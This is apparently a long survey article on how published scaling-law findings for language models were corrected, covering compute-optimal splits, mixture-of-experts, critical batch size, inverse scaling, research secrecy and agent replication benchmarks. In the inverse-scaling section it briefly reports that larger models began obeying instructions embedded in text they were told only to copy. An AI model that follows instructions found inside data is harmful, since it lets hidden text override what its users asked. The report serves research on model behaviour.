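The researchers used Farseer, a public collection of 404 training runs, and 134 runs of their own. On Farseer, they estimated directly from neighboring runs how the benefit of extra parameters changed with the amount of data. Under DeepMind's formula, the benefit should stay the same as data increases, but they found that it changed across the whole collection. Their fits to the two collections gave values of k between 0.31 and 0.45.

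The new formula also made better predictions. On Meta's runs, DeepMind's formula missed the losses of three much larger models by an average of 5.2%, compared with 0.7% for the new one. On Farseer, the two had similar errors for the very largest runs (2.5% and 2.3%). The new formula was more than twice as accurate when only the model size or only the amount of data went beyond the fitted range. DeepMind's formula did worst where models were very large or very small for their data. Its shortcomings on these two collections are therefore well established, at least for such runs.

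How this affects the best split between model size and data is much less certain. Raising the sum of the penalties to a power doesn't change where that sum is lowest, so the rule αA/N^α = βB/D^β still holds. The recommended split changes only because the fit produces different values of A, B, α and β.

The change is large on Farseer, where DeepMind's formula implies a size exponent of about 0.49 and the new one about 0.56. Two estimates that used no loss formula gave about 0.57. Videau and colleagues write that the recommended tokens per parameter differ 100-fold "at frontier compute scales", but their appendix gives a gap of roughly 10 to 20 times at 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, about half the budget of the largest Llama 3 model. At that budget, DeepMind's formula recommends about 380 tokens per parameter and the alternatives recommend 20 to 40. With the reported exponents, the gap grows only about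 1.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, so reaching 100-fold would take millions of times more compute.

Even the smaller figure is an extrapolation to nearly 5,000 times the largest run in the main Farseer collection. It also doesn't carry over to Meta's own runs, where the two formulas give size exponents of about 0.48 and 0.46. Under the new formula, the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises slightly with compute on Meta's runs but falls on Farseer's. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), an IsoFLOP study, also found that the best ratio falls for larger models. Its size exponent of 0.575 would halve the ratio for every hundredfold increase in compute.

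On the original Chinchilla runs, k was 0.77 and the new formula had no clear advantage. It predicted runs with more data slightly better and runs with larger models slightly worse. Videau and colleagues suggest that training settings explain part of the difference between collections. They and the Farseer team tuned the learning rate and batch size for both model size and amount of data, and they warn that poor tuning could hide an interaction between model size and data. So k may reflect the training recipe as much as any general property of language models.

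### Fits that match the data equally well

The new formula also changes the estimate of E, the loss that no model could remove. On Farseer, the estimate falls from 0.45 to 0.03, which taken literally would mean that a large enough model could predict the text almost perfectly. Videau and colleagues don't believe this. Their runs are all too small to distinguish a low E that the loss approaches slowly from a high E that it approaches quickly.

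This ambiguity exists even when everyone agrees on the formula. Mlodozeniec and Frei, whose tests had found that equally good fits of DeepMind's formula could give very different forecasts, built an example in which a better search can't help. They generated ten noisy data points between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOPs and fitted a simple curve of loss against compute. Two versions of the curve had fitting errors less than 0.12% apart, and the researchers proved that the better one's error was within 0.02% of the lowest possible. Extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the two curves differed 74.6-fold on the compute needed to reach the same loss.

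They deliberately made the example ambiguous by having the underlying curve change slope partway. It proves that a perfect fit can leave the forecast undecided, but doesn't show how often this happens. For the four real collections of runs they tested, including Chinchilla and Llama 3, they couldn't tell real ambiguity from an imperfect search, because proving the full range of forecasts for five constants took too much computing. The search can certainly miss the best fit. On the Llama 3 data, it found a better fit from 32 initial guesses than from 3,125.

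The forecasts for the real collections all assumed 20 tokens per parameter, so the differences between them concern how quickly loss falls as compute grows. They don't mean that the best model size is equally uncertain. A lab that uses a single fitted curve to decide whether a much larger run is worth the money may still be relying on an arbitrary choice among many possible curves.

More runs of the same size may not help much, but a few larger ones could. The Marin Project, an open research effort, fitted its Delphi scaling law to 81 small runs and held out seven larger ones to test its predictions. The largest used 10^23 FLOPs, almost 300 times the compute of the biggest run in the fit.

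### How the choice of runs changes the exponent

Researchers also have to decide which runs to include. To measure how much this matters, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Gemstones*, trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, including unusually deep and unusually wide ones. They trained each model on 350 billion tokens, saved a copy every 2 billion, and made the more than 4,000 copies public.

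They then estimated the size exponent repeatedly, changing one choice at a time:

| Runs included | Version of the fixed-size method | Parametric method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.458 | 0.697 |
| First 100 billion tokens only | 0.499 | 0.699 |
| After 120 billion tokens only | 0.799 | 0.752 |
| Half the learning rate | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| Learning rate lowered to zero at the end | 0.597 | 0.699 |

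With 100 times as much compute, the model should be about 8 times larger if the exponent is 0.458 and about 40 times larger if it is 0.799.

Some of these results are plainly artifacts. At 20 tokens per parameter, even the largest Gemstones model needs only about 40 billion tokens, so discarding everything before 120 billion removes the best split between parameters and tokens at each compute budget. The best remaining choice is usually the largest model available, trained on just over 120 billion tokens. Since the number of tokens then hardly changes, model size has to grow almost in proportion to compute, which pushes the exponent toward 1 and makes the 0.799 weak evidence about language models.

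The gap between 0.458 and 0.697 is harder to explain, because both estimates use all the runs. One possible cause is that every model trained with batches of about 4 million tokens, far larger than the batches Porian and colleagues found best for small models. Nobody has repeated the experiment with the batch size tuned for each model size, so it isn't clear how much of the gap would remain.

The exponent fitted to DeepMind's runs also depends on which runs are included. Besiroglu and colleagues got 0.51 from 240 of them. Czech and colleagues kept the 217 that used less than 10^21 FLOPs and got between 0.557 and 0.567, depending on how they measured errors. McLeish and colleagues kept only runs from five model sizes, which other researchers had suggested was enough for a scaling law, and got 0.612. These exponents are all well below OpenAI's 0.73, but they differ too much to determine the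 best model size for a run thousands of times larger.

Results also differ depending on whether a lab is trying to save operations or time. The deep Gemstones models reached a lower loss than the wide ones for the same number of operations, but the wide models usually did better for the same number of hours on the chips. This was because the software that McLeish and colleagues used to divide the work among chips ran the wide models faster. Neither ranking is a mistake, and a lab with different software could get a different ranking by time from the same models.

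## Corrections to other published scaling findings

Researchers have corrected other scaling findings besides the split between model size and data. Three of them concerned models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the largest batch worth using, and tasks on which larger models did worse. The original measurements mostly held up for the models tested. The errors came from extending them to conditions the experiments hadn't covered.

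### Mixture-of-experts models

An ordinary, or dense, language model uses all its parameters on every token. A *mixture-of-experts* model has many versions of some of its layers, called experts. A small component called a router sends each token to one or a few of them. The model can therefore have many times more parameters than a dense one while doing almost the same amount of arithmetic per token.

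In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), Clark, de las Casas and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much the extra parameters help. They trained 168 models that used 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters per token, with up to 512 experts and three methods of routing. Leaving aside an adjustment for very low and very high numbers of experts, they fitted

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d,

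where N is the number of parameters used per token and E is the number of experts. The constant b is negative, so adding experts lowers the loss. But c is positive, so experts help less as the model grows. With the best routing method, the fitted slopes imply that 64 experts cut the loss by about 14% for the smallest models and 8% for the largest. The benefit reaches zero at N = 10^(−b/c), which came to 937 billion parameters for the best method and 85 billion and 83 billion for the other two.

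Every model in the routing paper was trained on 130 billion tokens, with the same batch size and number of updates as OpenAI's 2020 experiments. The smallest models therefore got almost 8,700 tokens per parameter and the largest got 100. A model at the 937-billion-parameter cutoff would get 0.14. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, published the following month, advised against training any model on so few tokens for its size. The routing paper's four lead authors were also Chinchilla authors.

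Clark and colleagues themselves warned that the cutoffs depended heavily on the number of tokens and would probably rise with more training. They had also found that training a 15-million-parameter model four times longer lowered its loss by 0.05 without experts and by 0.07 with 512 experts. The cutoffs were also sensitive to small changes in b and c, because these constants determine an exponent. Rounded to three decimals, as printed in the paper, the constants give 32 billion for the method with a reported cutoff of 85 billion, and 215 billion for the method with a reported cutoff of 83 billion.

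Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied both the amount of data and the size of the experts. Their group, based mainly at the University of Warsaw and the Polish research institute IDEAS NCBR, trained more than 100 models on 16 billion to 130 billion tokens. They split each standard expert into as many as 16 smaller ones and sent each token to proportionally more of them, which kept the amount of computation the same, apart from routing.

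Smaller experts can be combined in more ways. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) gives the example of text on three topics in three languages. A model that uses one expert at a time needs nine experts, one for each combination of topic and language. A model that uses two smaller experts at a time needs six, three for topics and three for languages.

Krajewski and colleagues' fitted law predicts that mixture-of-experts models outperform dense models at every compute budget when data and expert size are both chosen well, and that the advantage grows with scale. A dense model would need 20 times as much compute to match the best mixture-of-experts model at 10^20 FLOPs, and more than 40 times as much above 10^25 FLOPs. The standard expert size was almost never the best.

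Their explanation for DeepMind's cutoff is weaker, because their own constants don't support it. They argued that mixture-of-experts models need longer training, so dense models eventually perform better if models grow while the amount of data stays fixed. In their formula, the penalty for training on only D tokens is 30.8/D^0.147 for mixture-of-experts models and 26.7/D^0.127 for dense ones. At 130 billion tokens, the penalties are 0.72 and 1.04. For very large models, the penalties for model size differ by much less than this, so the mixture-of-experts model would stay ahead however large both became. Either the formula fails for huge models with little training, or the cutoff came partly from something else, such as DeepMind's equation or its routing methods. Nobody appears to have compared very large models of both kinds at 130 billion tokens and again with more.

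The correction also relied on smaller models than the original study, with at most 85 million parameters used per token, compared with DeepMind's 1.3 billion. The largest runs took about 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, so the 40-fold saving is an extrapolation to about 500,000 times as much compute. In most runs, the models had 64 times as many parameters in their expert layers as they used per token. The researchers followed DeepMind's advice in fixing this ratio, and checked a ratio of 16 in a smaller experiment.

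Later work has kept the main lesson. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier laws, of which only DeepMind's omits the amount of data. By 2026, many developers favored mixture-of-experts models, which suggests they didn't expect the advantage to disappear. How much compute these models save at the largest budgets is much less certain.

### The largest efficient batch

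A larger batch lets a lab split the work of each update across more chips and finish training sooner, but the time savings diminish beyond the critical batch size.

In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, working with OpenAI's Dota team, proposed a cheap way to predict that size. Each training example suggests a slightly different adjustment to the parameters, called its gradient. Averaging over a batch cancels some of the disagreement. If the loss near the current parameters is roughly quadratic, the most progress one update can make is

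ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B),

where B is the batch size and B_noise is the *gradient noise scale*. When B is far below B_noise, doubling the batch almost doubles the progress. When the two are equal, the update makes half the progress that an unlimited batch would.

Calculating B_noise exactly requires knowing how sharply the loss curves in every direction, which is expensive. McCandlish and colleagues simplified it by assuming equal curvature in all directions, which gives

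B_simple = tr(Σ)/|G|².

The numerator is the total variance of the individual gradients, and the denominator is the squared length of the average gradient. A lab can measure both during an ordinary training run.

They compared this number with critical batch sizes found by training at many batch sizes, on tasks from recognizing handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. The number was usually right to within a factor of ten, even though the critical batch sizes ranged from 20 examples to more than 10 million. For the hardest version of Dota, they had only a lower bound on the critical batch size. The number was significantly too low for two image-generating models.

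McCandlish and colleagues acknowledged that the derivation relied on "many unfounded assumptions". Their only language model was a single-layer LSTM, a design since replaced by transformers. They also predicted that model size would affect the critical batch size almost entirely through the loss, since larger models reach lower losses and the critical batch size grows as the loss falls. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, the critical batch size likewise depends only on the loss.

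That prediction is hard to check in ordinary training, because labs usually give larger models more data. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of model size and data. They trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and defined the critical batch size as the batch size at which training takes 20% more data than with a small batch.

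The critical batch size rose with model size N as N^0.47 when data grew in proportion to N, but only as N^0.087 when every model trained on 3.07 billion tokens. A model eight times as large could therefore use a batch about 2.7 times as large with eight times the data, but only 1.2 times as large with the same data. Training 302-million-parameter models for different lengths of time confirmed that the amount of data was responsible for the difference.

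The 20% increase in critical batch size conflicts with the idea that it depends only on the loss. According to the formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to DeepMind's runs, increasing a model trained on 3.07 billion tokens from 151 million to 1.2 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 11%. Under OpenAI's 2020 rule, that should raise the critical batch size by roughly 75%. The comparison is rough because the training text and the definitions of critical batch size differed.

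Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, tested the noise scale on two of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took copies saved at different stages of training and continued training each one for 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. They looked for the largest batch size that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss from smaller batches.

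The noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude for both models, and for the larger one it didn't follow the same pattern over time. Merrill and colleagues point to two assumptions in the theory behind it. One is plain gradient descent, but language models usually train with the Adam optimizer, which rescales each parameter's adjustment. The other is equal curvature in all directions. The 2018 experiments had included Adam on some tasks and still found good agreement, so Adam alone may not explain the failure. Merrill and colleagues didn't test the two assumptions separately.

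They found that the critical batch size starts near zero, rises quickly and levels off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. A fixed batch is therefore too large at the start of training or smaller than it could be later. To use this, they trained three 1-billion-parameter models on 658 billion tokens each:

| Documents per batch | Updates saved | Final loss | Loss on correct answers to test questions (bits per byte) |
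| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| Raised from 1,024 to 4,096 | 43% | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |

Raising the batch size during training saved 43% of the updates and did no clear harm. Its loss was slightly lower than the small batch's, but this is weak evidence because each method was run only once and the small batch did slightly better on the test questions. The large fixed batch came within 0.002 of the small batch's loss and saved far more updates, so the case for starting small depends mostly on the test-question results.

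The idea of a critical batch size has held up in these tests, and the newer experiments consistently show that it depends mainly on the amount of training data and little on model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) already applies this result. It sets batch sizes with Zhang and colleagues' rule, 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens, then subtracts 20% for safety and rounds down to a power of two. For 20 billion training tokens, the rule gives 1.59 million tokens, and the adjustments reduce the batch size to about 1.05 million.

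It is still unclear how far the rule extends. Under it, the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, but Merrill and colleagues could not tell whether the leveling off they saw within a run would produce that growth. The absolute numbers are also hard to compare, because training at OpenAI's critical batch size takes twice the minimum amount of data, whereas Zhang and colleagues allowed only 20% extra.

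### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Scaling laws predict the average loss on ordinary text, but a lower average loss doesn't guarantee better results on every task. In 2022, researchers from New York University, Anthropic and other organizations ran a contest to find tasks that show *inverse scaling*, where performance falls as models improve at predicting text. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reported that 11 of the 99 entries won prizes, all third prizes.

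The winning tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize were easy for people. In one, the model had to redefine π as 462 and then give its first digit. In another, it had to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the quote ended in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to choose the familiar "fonder". The organizers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including some that contestants couldn't access, so entrants couldn't have tailored their tasks to every model. Most of the declines in performance with model size appeared in most of the model families.

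Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested whether those trends continued in larger models. They used Google's PaLM models, which have 1 billion to 540 billion parameters. Training the largest took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, roughly five times as much as any model in the contest. On six of the 11 tasks, performance fell and then rose as the models grew. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and on one, performance improved throughout.

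Wei and colleagues suggested that many of the tasks contain an easier task that a model can do instead of the real one. An example is the question "A beagle is not a type of ___?", with the options "dog" and "pigeon". A small model guesses and is right about half the time. A medium-sized model links beagles to dogs but doesn't account for the "not", so it picks "dog" and does worse than chance. A large enough model accounts for the "not". This explanation fits the U shape, but Wei and colleagues called it speculative and didn't test it.

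They also tried putting one solved example before each question, and none of the four remaining tasks then showed inverse scaling. Three became U-shaped and one became flat. For a logic task, they added step-by-step reasoning to the example, and models of every size then scored almost perfectly. So some of the original trends depended on question format as well as model size.

The largest model can still do poorly when the curve is U-shaped. On several tasks, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM was no better than the 1-billion-parameter one. The smallest models' scores can also be misleading. In the logic task, every correct answer was "Yes", so a model that always answered "Yes" would get a perfect score without any reasoning. Because the largest PaLM was a single model from one family, its recovery might have come partly from its training data.

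After the contest, McKenzie and colleagues received mixed results from OpenAI's GPT-4 on five tasks. GPT-4 was almost perfect on the logic task. It also did well at choosing which new fact would help answer a question, although PaLM had still shown inverse scaling on that task. But on the task of altering famous quotes, where the largest PaLM had recovered slightly, GPT-4 did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model.

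Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. One task required models to repeat or capitalize sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Models improved up to about 10^21 FLOPs as they learned to copy the text, then got worse because they began to follow those instructions.

McKenzie and colleagues accepted that even the direction of a trend in small models may not hold in larger ones. Inverse scaling is real over some ranges of model size, but a downward curve is weak evidence about a model well outside the range tested. The same caution applies to using these results in 2026, since Meta's largest Llama 3 model was already trained with 15 times as much compute as PaLM.

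### What the cases share

The most common fault was keeping something fixed that should have changed with scale, as OpenAI did with its warmup in 2020 and DeepMind did with the training data and expert size for its mixture-of-experts models. In the inverse-scaling contest, the main results came from questions without solved examples, and the tests could go no further than the largest available models. The batch-size case was partly the reverse, because model size and data usually grew together and researchers had to hold each one fixed in turn to see which mattered.

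As with OpenAI's 2020 rule, a good fit doesn't reveal this kind of error, because the effect of a shared setting becomes part of the fitted constants.

The corrections differed in how much they overturned. The newer mixture-of-experts law removed a predicted limit but strengthened the case for using such models. The batch-size studies rejected one way of estimating a quantity but kept the quantity itself. Google's inverse-scaling result reversed some trends and left others in place. Academic groups could challenge the mixture-of-experts and batch-size findings with fairly small models, while the inverse-scaling test needed a model larger than any in the contest. The corrections appeared from months to almost six years after the original findings.

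These cases are known only because somebody corrected them, so they can't be used to estimate how many errors remain. They probably also overrepresent errors that take little compute to find, since few groups can check a claim that fails only at the largest compute budgets. A better estimate would require picking published laws at random, including ones nobody doubts, and repeating the experiments while varying the settings the originals held fixed, which nobody appears to have done.

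## How long the errors lasted and what exposed them

The table lists seven of these errors and the time between each one's original publication and its first published correction. The delays ranged from 20 months to almost six years, with a median of 26 months.

| Error | Published | Corrected | Delay (months) | Who corrected it | What they needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's size exponent of 0.73 | January 2020 | March 2022 | 26 | DeepMind | More than 400 training runs, then Chinchilla |
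| The cause of that error | January 2020 | June 2024 | 53 | Porian and colleagues; Pearce and Song | More than 900 small runs; algebra and a few tiny models |
| DeepMind's parametric fit | March 2022 | April 2024 | 25 | Besiroglu and colleagues | One figure from DeepMind's paper |
| Bias in the IsoFLOP method | March 2022 | March 2026 | 48 | Czech and colleagues | Algebra and simulated data |
| Llama 3's split between size and data | July 2024 | March 2026 | 20 | Czech and colleagues | One figure from Meta's paper |
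| Size limit on the benefit of experts | February 2022 | February 2024 | 24 | Krajewski and colleagues | More than 100 small models |
| Critical batch size set by loss alone | December 2018 | October 2024 | 70 | Zhang and colleagues | Models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters |

The Llama 3 entry is the least certain, because nobody has trained the model that would settle it. The batch-size entry gives only the first correction; seven months later, Merrill and colleagues found that the gradient noise scale was far too low.

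### What the delays leave out

Each delay is the time between two publications, so it doesn't show how long people inside a lab believed the wrong result. DeepMind had to train several hundred models and then Chinchilla before it could publish in March 2022, so its researchers must have doubted OpenAI's rule well before then.

OpenAI may also have noticed the problem early, but there seems to be no public record of when it stopped following its own rule. The one firsthand account, Diogo Almeida's blog post, suggests that the mistake was hard to see from inside. But Almeida admits only to having missed it personally, which is weak evidence of what others at the company knew.

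The delays also don't measure how long an error persisted after its correction. In October 2026, 28 months after the two studies of what caused OpenAI's result, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still attributed that result to using early losses instead of runs trained to convergence. But DeepMind's compute-optimal models weren't trained to convergence either, and Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.497 without any learning-rate decay. The survey also describes 20 tokens per parameter as a calibration that doesn't follow cleanly from the fitted coefficients. That is true of DeepMind's faulty coefficients, but the corrected ones give about 20.

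The table can't include uncorrected errors, which have no end date, or errors that a lab found and fixed privately.

### What each correction required

The corrections that took the fewest resources weren't the fastest. DeepMind used far more resources than anyone else in the table and published after 26 months. The IsoFLOP bias lasted 48 months, although exposing it took only algebra and simulated data, with no training runs. Czech and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had studied in detail how sensitive the method was to its approximations.

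Visible contradictions seem to have mattered more than cost in exposing the errors. DeepMind's paper contradicted OpenAI's, and Porian and colleagues, and separately Pearce and Song, set out to explain why. The parametric fit contradicted DeepMind's other two estimates, and its reported confidence interval was implausibly narrow. The IsoFLOP bias produced no such contradiction, because in the simplest case it shifts the estimated best model size without changing the exponent that researchers compare. Seven cases are too few to prove this, but it would explain why the IsoFLOP bias went unnoticed for so long even though it is easy to demonstrate.

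The groups that made the corrections also had different resources. DeepMind had a reason to check the rule, because it was planning its own training runs, and it had the chips to do so. The university groups had neither, but they could work with small models because that was where OpenAI's error arose. Small models wouldn't have helped them with an error that appears only in large ones. Google had already trained PaLM, so it could test the inverse-scaling trends within months.

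Epoch AI needed only a figure to find the error, and luckily DeepMind had published it as a vector graphic. A low-resolution image might have hidden the error, since the published formula was only slightly off. Czech and colleagues were also lucky that Meta had published its figure as a vector graphic.

Even then, Epoch needed a DeepMind author to explain the cause. Without that explanation, the corrected constants would still have been available, but other researchers might not have learned to avoid averaging the errors.

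Openness also made the corrections quick to check. Derek Jones published a critique of Epoch's reconstruction within 11 days, and Besiroglu could answer it using the same published figure.

### Why several labs did not mean several checks

Many users of OpenAI's rule could have tested it, but the four largest models of early 2022 were all trained on far fewer than 20 tokens per parameter: about 1.7 for GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, 1.1 for Gopher and 0.5 for Megatron-Turing NLG.

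Revealing the error required comparing one of these models with a model that used the same compute but had fewer parameters and more training text, rather than comparing them with one another. None of the developers appears to have published such a comparison before DeepMind did. They had adopted OpenAI's conclusion without repeating the experiments behind it, so the four large models provided almost no independent evidence about how to split compute between parameters and text.

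Each company was probably reasonable not to refit the law, since that would have taken hundreds of extra runs, and the published curves were very smooth and came from the field's leading lab. OpenAI's follow-up in October 2020 seemed to confirm the rule, but it used some of the same flawed methods.

Besides the developers already mentioned, Czech and colleagues list the self-driving company Waymo and the Arc Institute, a biology research organization, among the users of the IsoFLOP method. These groups trained their own models, so their estimates do test DeepMind's exponent. But they all fitted parabolas, so agreement between their results doesn't show that fitting a parabola gives accurate estimates.

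### How often papers give the needed details

An outsider can only repeat an experiment that its paper describes. Few scaling papers describe theirs fully, according to Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 such papers on language, vision and other kinds of models:

| What the paper provides | Papers out of 51 |
| --- | --- |
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| A description of the training setup | 40 |
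| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| A description of how the models were evaluated | 29 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Measured scores or saved models | 17 |

The missing details are the kind that caused the errors in the OpenAI and DeepMind papers. Fifteen papers omit the rule for counting parameters or compute, and 23 omit the procedure for fitting the curve. OpenAI's paper stated its counting rule and its warmup, and DeepMind's described its fitting procedure closely enough for Epoch to follow, so both were better documented than many in the survey. A similar error in a paper without those details could be mistaken for an ordinary difference between labs.

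Most of the papers that reported how many data points they used fitted each law to fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 papers trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no agreement on how far beyond its data a law can be trusted. They proposed a checklist covering the formula, the training setup, the measurements and the fit.

Their survey makes its own small error in saying that OpenAI's compute-optimal rule makes data grow as the 0.74 power of model size. OpenAI's recommended split implies a power of about 0.37. The 0.74 comes from a separate OpenAI estimate of how much text a larger model needs to avoid overfitting. Readers can easily catch the error because OpenAI's paper is public.

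### What labs have stopped publishing

Labs disclosed the details of how they trained their models less often after 2022. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute, hardware, dataset and training method, citing competition and safety.

The report did include a scaling law, a curve of loss against compute that OpenAI had fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. But OpenAI plotted compute as a fraction of GPT-4's own and didn't give the parameters or tokens behind each point, so nobody outside could refit the split of compute between the two. The accurate prediction doesn't prove that the split was right, because the 2020 experiments also produced a nearly correct curve of loss against compute from badly chosen model sizes.

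Google DeepMind has reportedly also become more restrictive about publishing. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Former researchers also told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work showing weaknesses in Google's models and in OpenAI's (Sherwood News, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). A current researcher doubts that DeepMind would now release the papers on the transformer, the design behind most language models (extract in Slashdot, 2025, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*).

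The Chinchilla paper would have raised every one of these concerns. It showed that a competitor's rule was wrong and that DeepMind's own largest model was too large for the amount of data it was trained on, and it gave rivals a way to train better models for the same money. With a six-month embargo, OpenAI's rule would have stood for only 32 months instead of 26, but it could have stood much longer if DeepMind had refused to publish.

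DeepMind might not refuse today. The company said in 2025 that it remained committed to publishing research. Frei, a DeepMind employee, co-wrote the October 2026 paper on ambiguous fits, and Meta researchers published a new loss formula in August 2026. Labs still publish work on how to fit scaling laws, but they rarely publish the laws and training runs behind their best models.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored developers on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index added questions and companies in 2025, which may explain part of the drop. Training data and training compute were among the areas where companies disclosed least.

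Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI zero for basic information about their models, including size. Developers that release their models' weights did better as a group, although Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were in the bottom half.

The situation in 2026 looks similar. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) cites an outside estimate of 5 trillion parameters for the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. As of early 2026, Czech and colleagues still counted the largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, among the open models trained with the most compute. Open projects such as Marin's Delphi publish scaling laws that anyone can check, but at much smaller compute budgets.

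Labs can neither correct nor copy a scaling law that a rival keeps secret. Secrecy could therefore in principle make labs more independent, because each would have to run its own experiments. OpenAI's 2020 error spread to other companies only because OpenAI published it.

The separation is far from complete, though, because researchers change jobs. Nolan, citing an analysis by the company Zeki Data, reports that of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. They presumably take what they know about scaling with them, including any mistakes, and outsiders cannot check it.

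### Cheap replication with nanochat

Small training runs have become very cheap, even as the largest have become harder to examine. *nanochat* (2025), an open-source program by Andrej Karpathy, trains a language model as capable as GPT-2 for about $48. GPT-2 itself cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019.

The program comes with a script for an IsoFLOP study. Wang (2026), a machine-learning blogger, says the study tests six model depths at each of four compute budgets, or 24 runs in all. In January 2026, Karpathy reported exponents of about 0.5 for both model size and data, according to Blockchain.News' *Nanochat Miniseries v1* (2026). These exponents agree with DeepMind's, although they come from the same parabola method. Training a family of models took about four hours and $100.

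The best ratio for nanochat was 8 tokens per parameter in Karpathy's January post and about 10.5 in Wang's account from March. Neither figure contradicts DeepMind's 20, because nanochat's ratio uses a different parameter count. According to the *Scaling laws* page of its documentation, that count includes the matrices inside the layers and the output layer. It leaves out a set of lookup tables that, by Wang's estimate, hold about 55% of all the parameters. Counting all the parameters would lower Wang's ratio to less than 5. The documentation partly attributes the low ratio to small models benefiting from more data per parameter, but that would make the ratio higher.

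Amateurs can now test the rule at home, though not very decisively. In August 2026, Giles's *A quick(ish) Chinchilla check* compared GPT-2-style models trained on 40 tokens per parameter with a larger model trained with the same compute at DeepMind's ratio. The larger model did better, but Giles thought the margin might be noise. A margin about that small is to be expected, since the formula from Besiroglu and colleagues predicts a difference of only 0.004 in loss for a model of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2.

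A GPT-2-level run takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOPs. At nanochat's price, the compute that Porian and colleagues used would cost roughly $3,600, and Chinchilla's about $700,000. A full test of the disputed Llama 3 split would cost around $45 million. Checking for errors in small models is therefore no longer prohibitively expensive, but checking for errors that appear only near the top of the range still is.

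Small runs can also mislead. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), Karpathy concludes from tuning nanochat that settings found on small models don't transfer to larger ones, so they need testing at the intended size. Conversely, OpenAI's warmup worked for large models but not for small ones.

### AI agents as replicators

AI agents can now do much of the work of fitting a scaling law. In *SLDBench v2*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight agent systems 30 problems built from real experiments. The agents had an hour per problem to find a formula that would predict the results of larger runs hidden from them. Meng and colleagues scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average.

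Given all the smaller runs, the agents' median scores were between 0.72 and 0.75, compared with 0.46 for a standard power law. The comparison slightly overstates the agents' advantage, because the researchers kept only problems on which the standard law did poorly.

The agents did much worse when they had to choose the experiments. They saw a list of possible runs, and each result they chose to see counted against a budget, usually by the amount of compute the run had originally taken. Median scores fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. The share of attempts that failed or did no better than guessing the average rose from 11% to 32%.

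Agents that bought every result did about as well as before, so the problem was which results the others bought. They preferred cheap runs, which often can't distinguish two formulas that agree at small scale but diverge at large scale. Low spending alone wasn't the problem, since Claude Opus 5.5 had the best median score while typically spending only 4% of the total cost of all the runs.

As of late 2026, AI agents are fairly good at reanalyzing another lab's results, as Epoch AI did with DeepMind's, but unreliable at designing a study like DeepMind's. Reanalysis depends on someone releasing the results, which were available for only a third of the papers in Li and colleagues' survey.

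Reproducing whole papers is harder. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on the central results of 100 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models, and 27% of those for which it had to train the model. Without the original code, the best rate was 15%. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent's main mistake was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

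Those rates probably understate what the best agents can do. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best overall in RECLAIM but ranked last of eight systems in SLDBench v2. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most published tests of research ability used models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It cites an early-2025 test in which the best agent replicated 27% of the machine-learning work and people replicated 41%.

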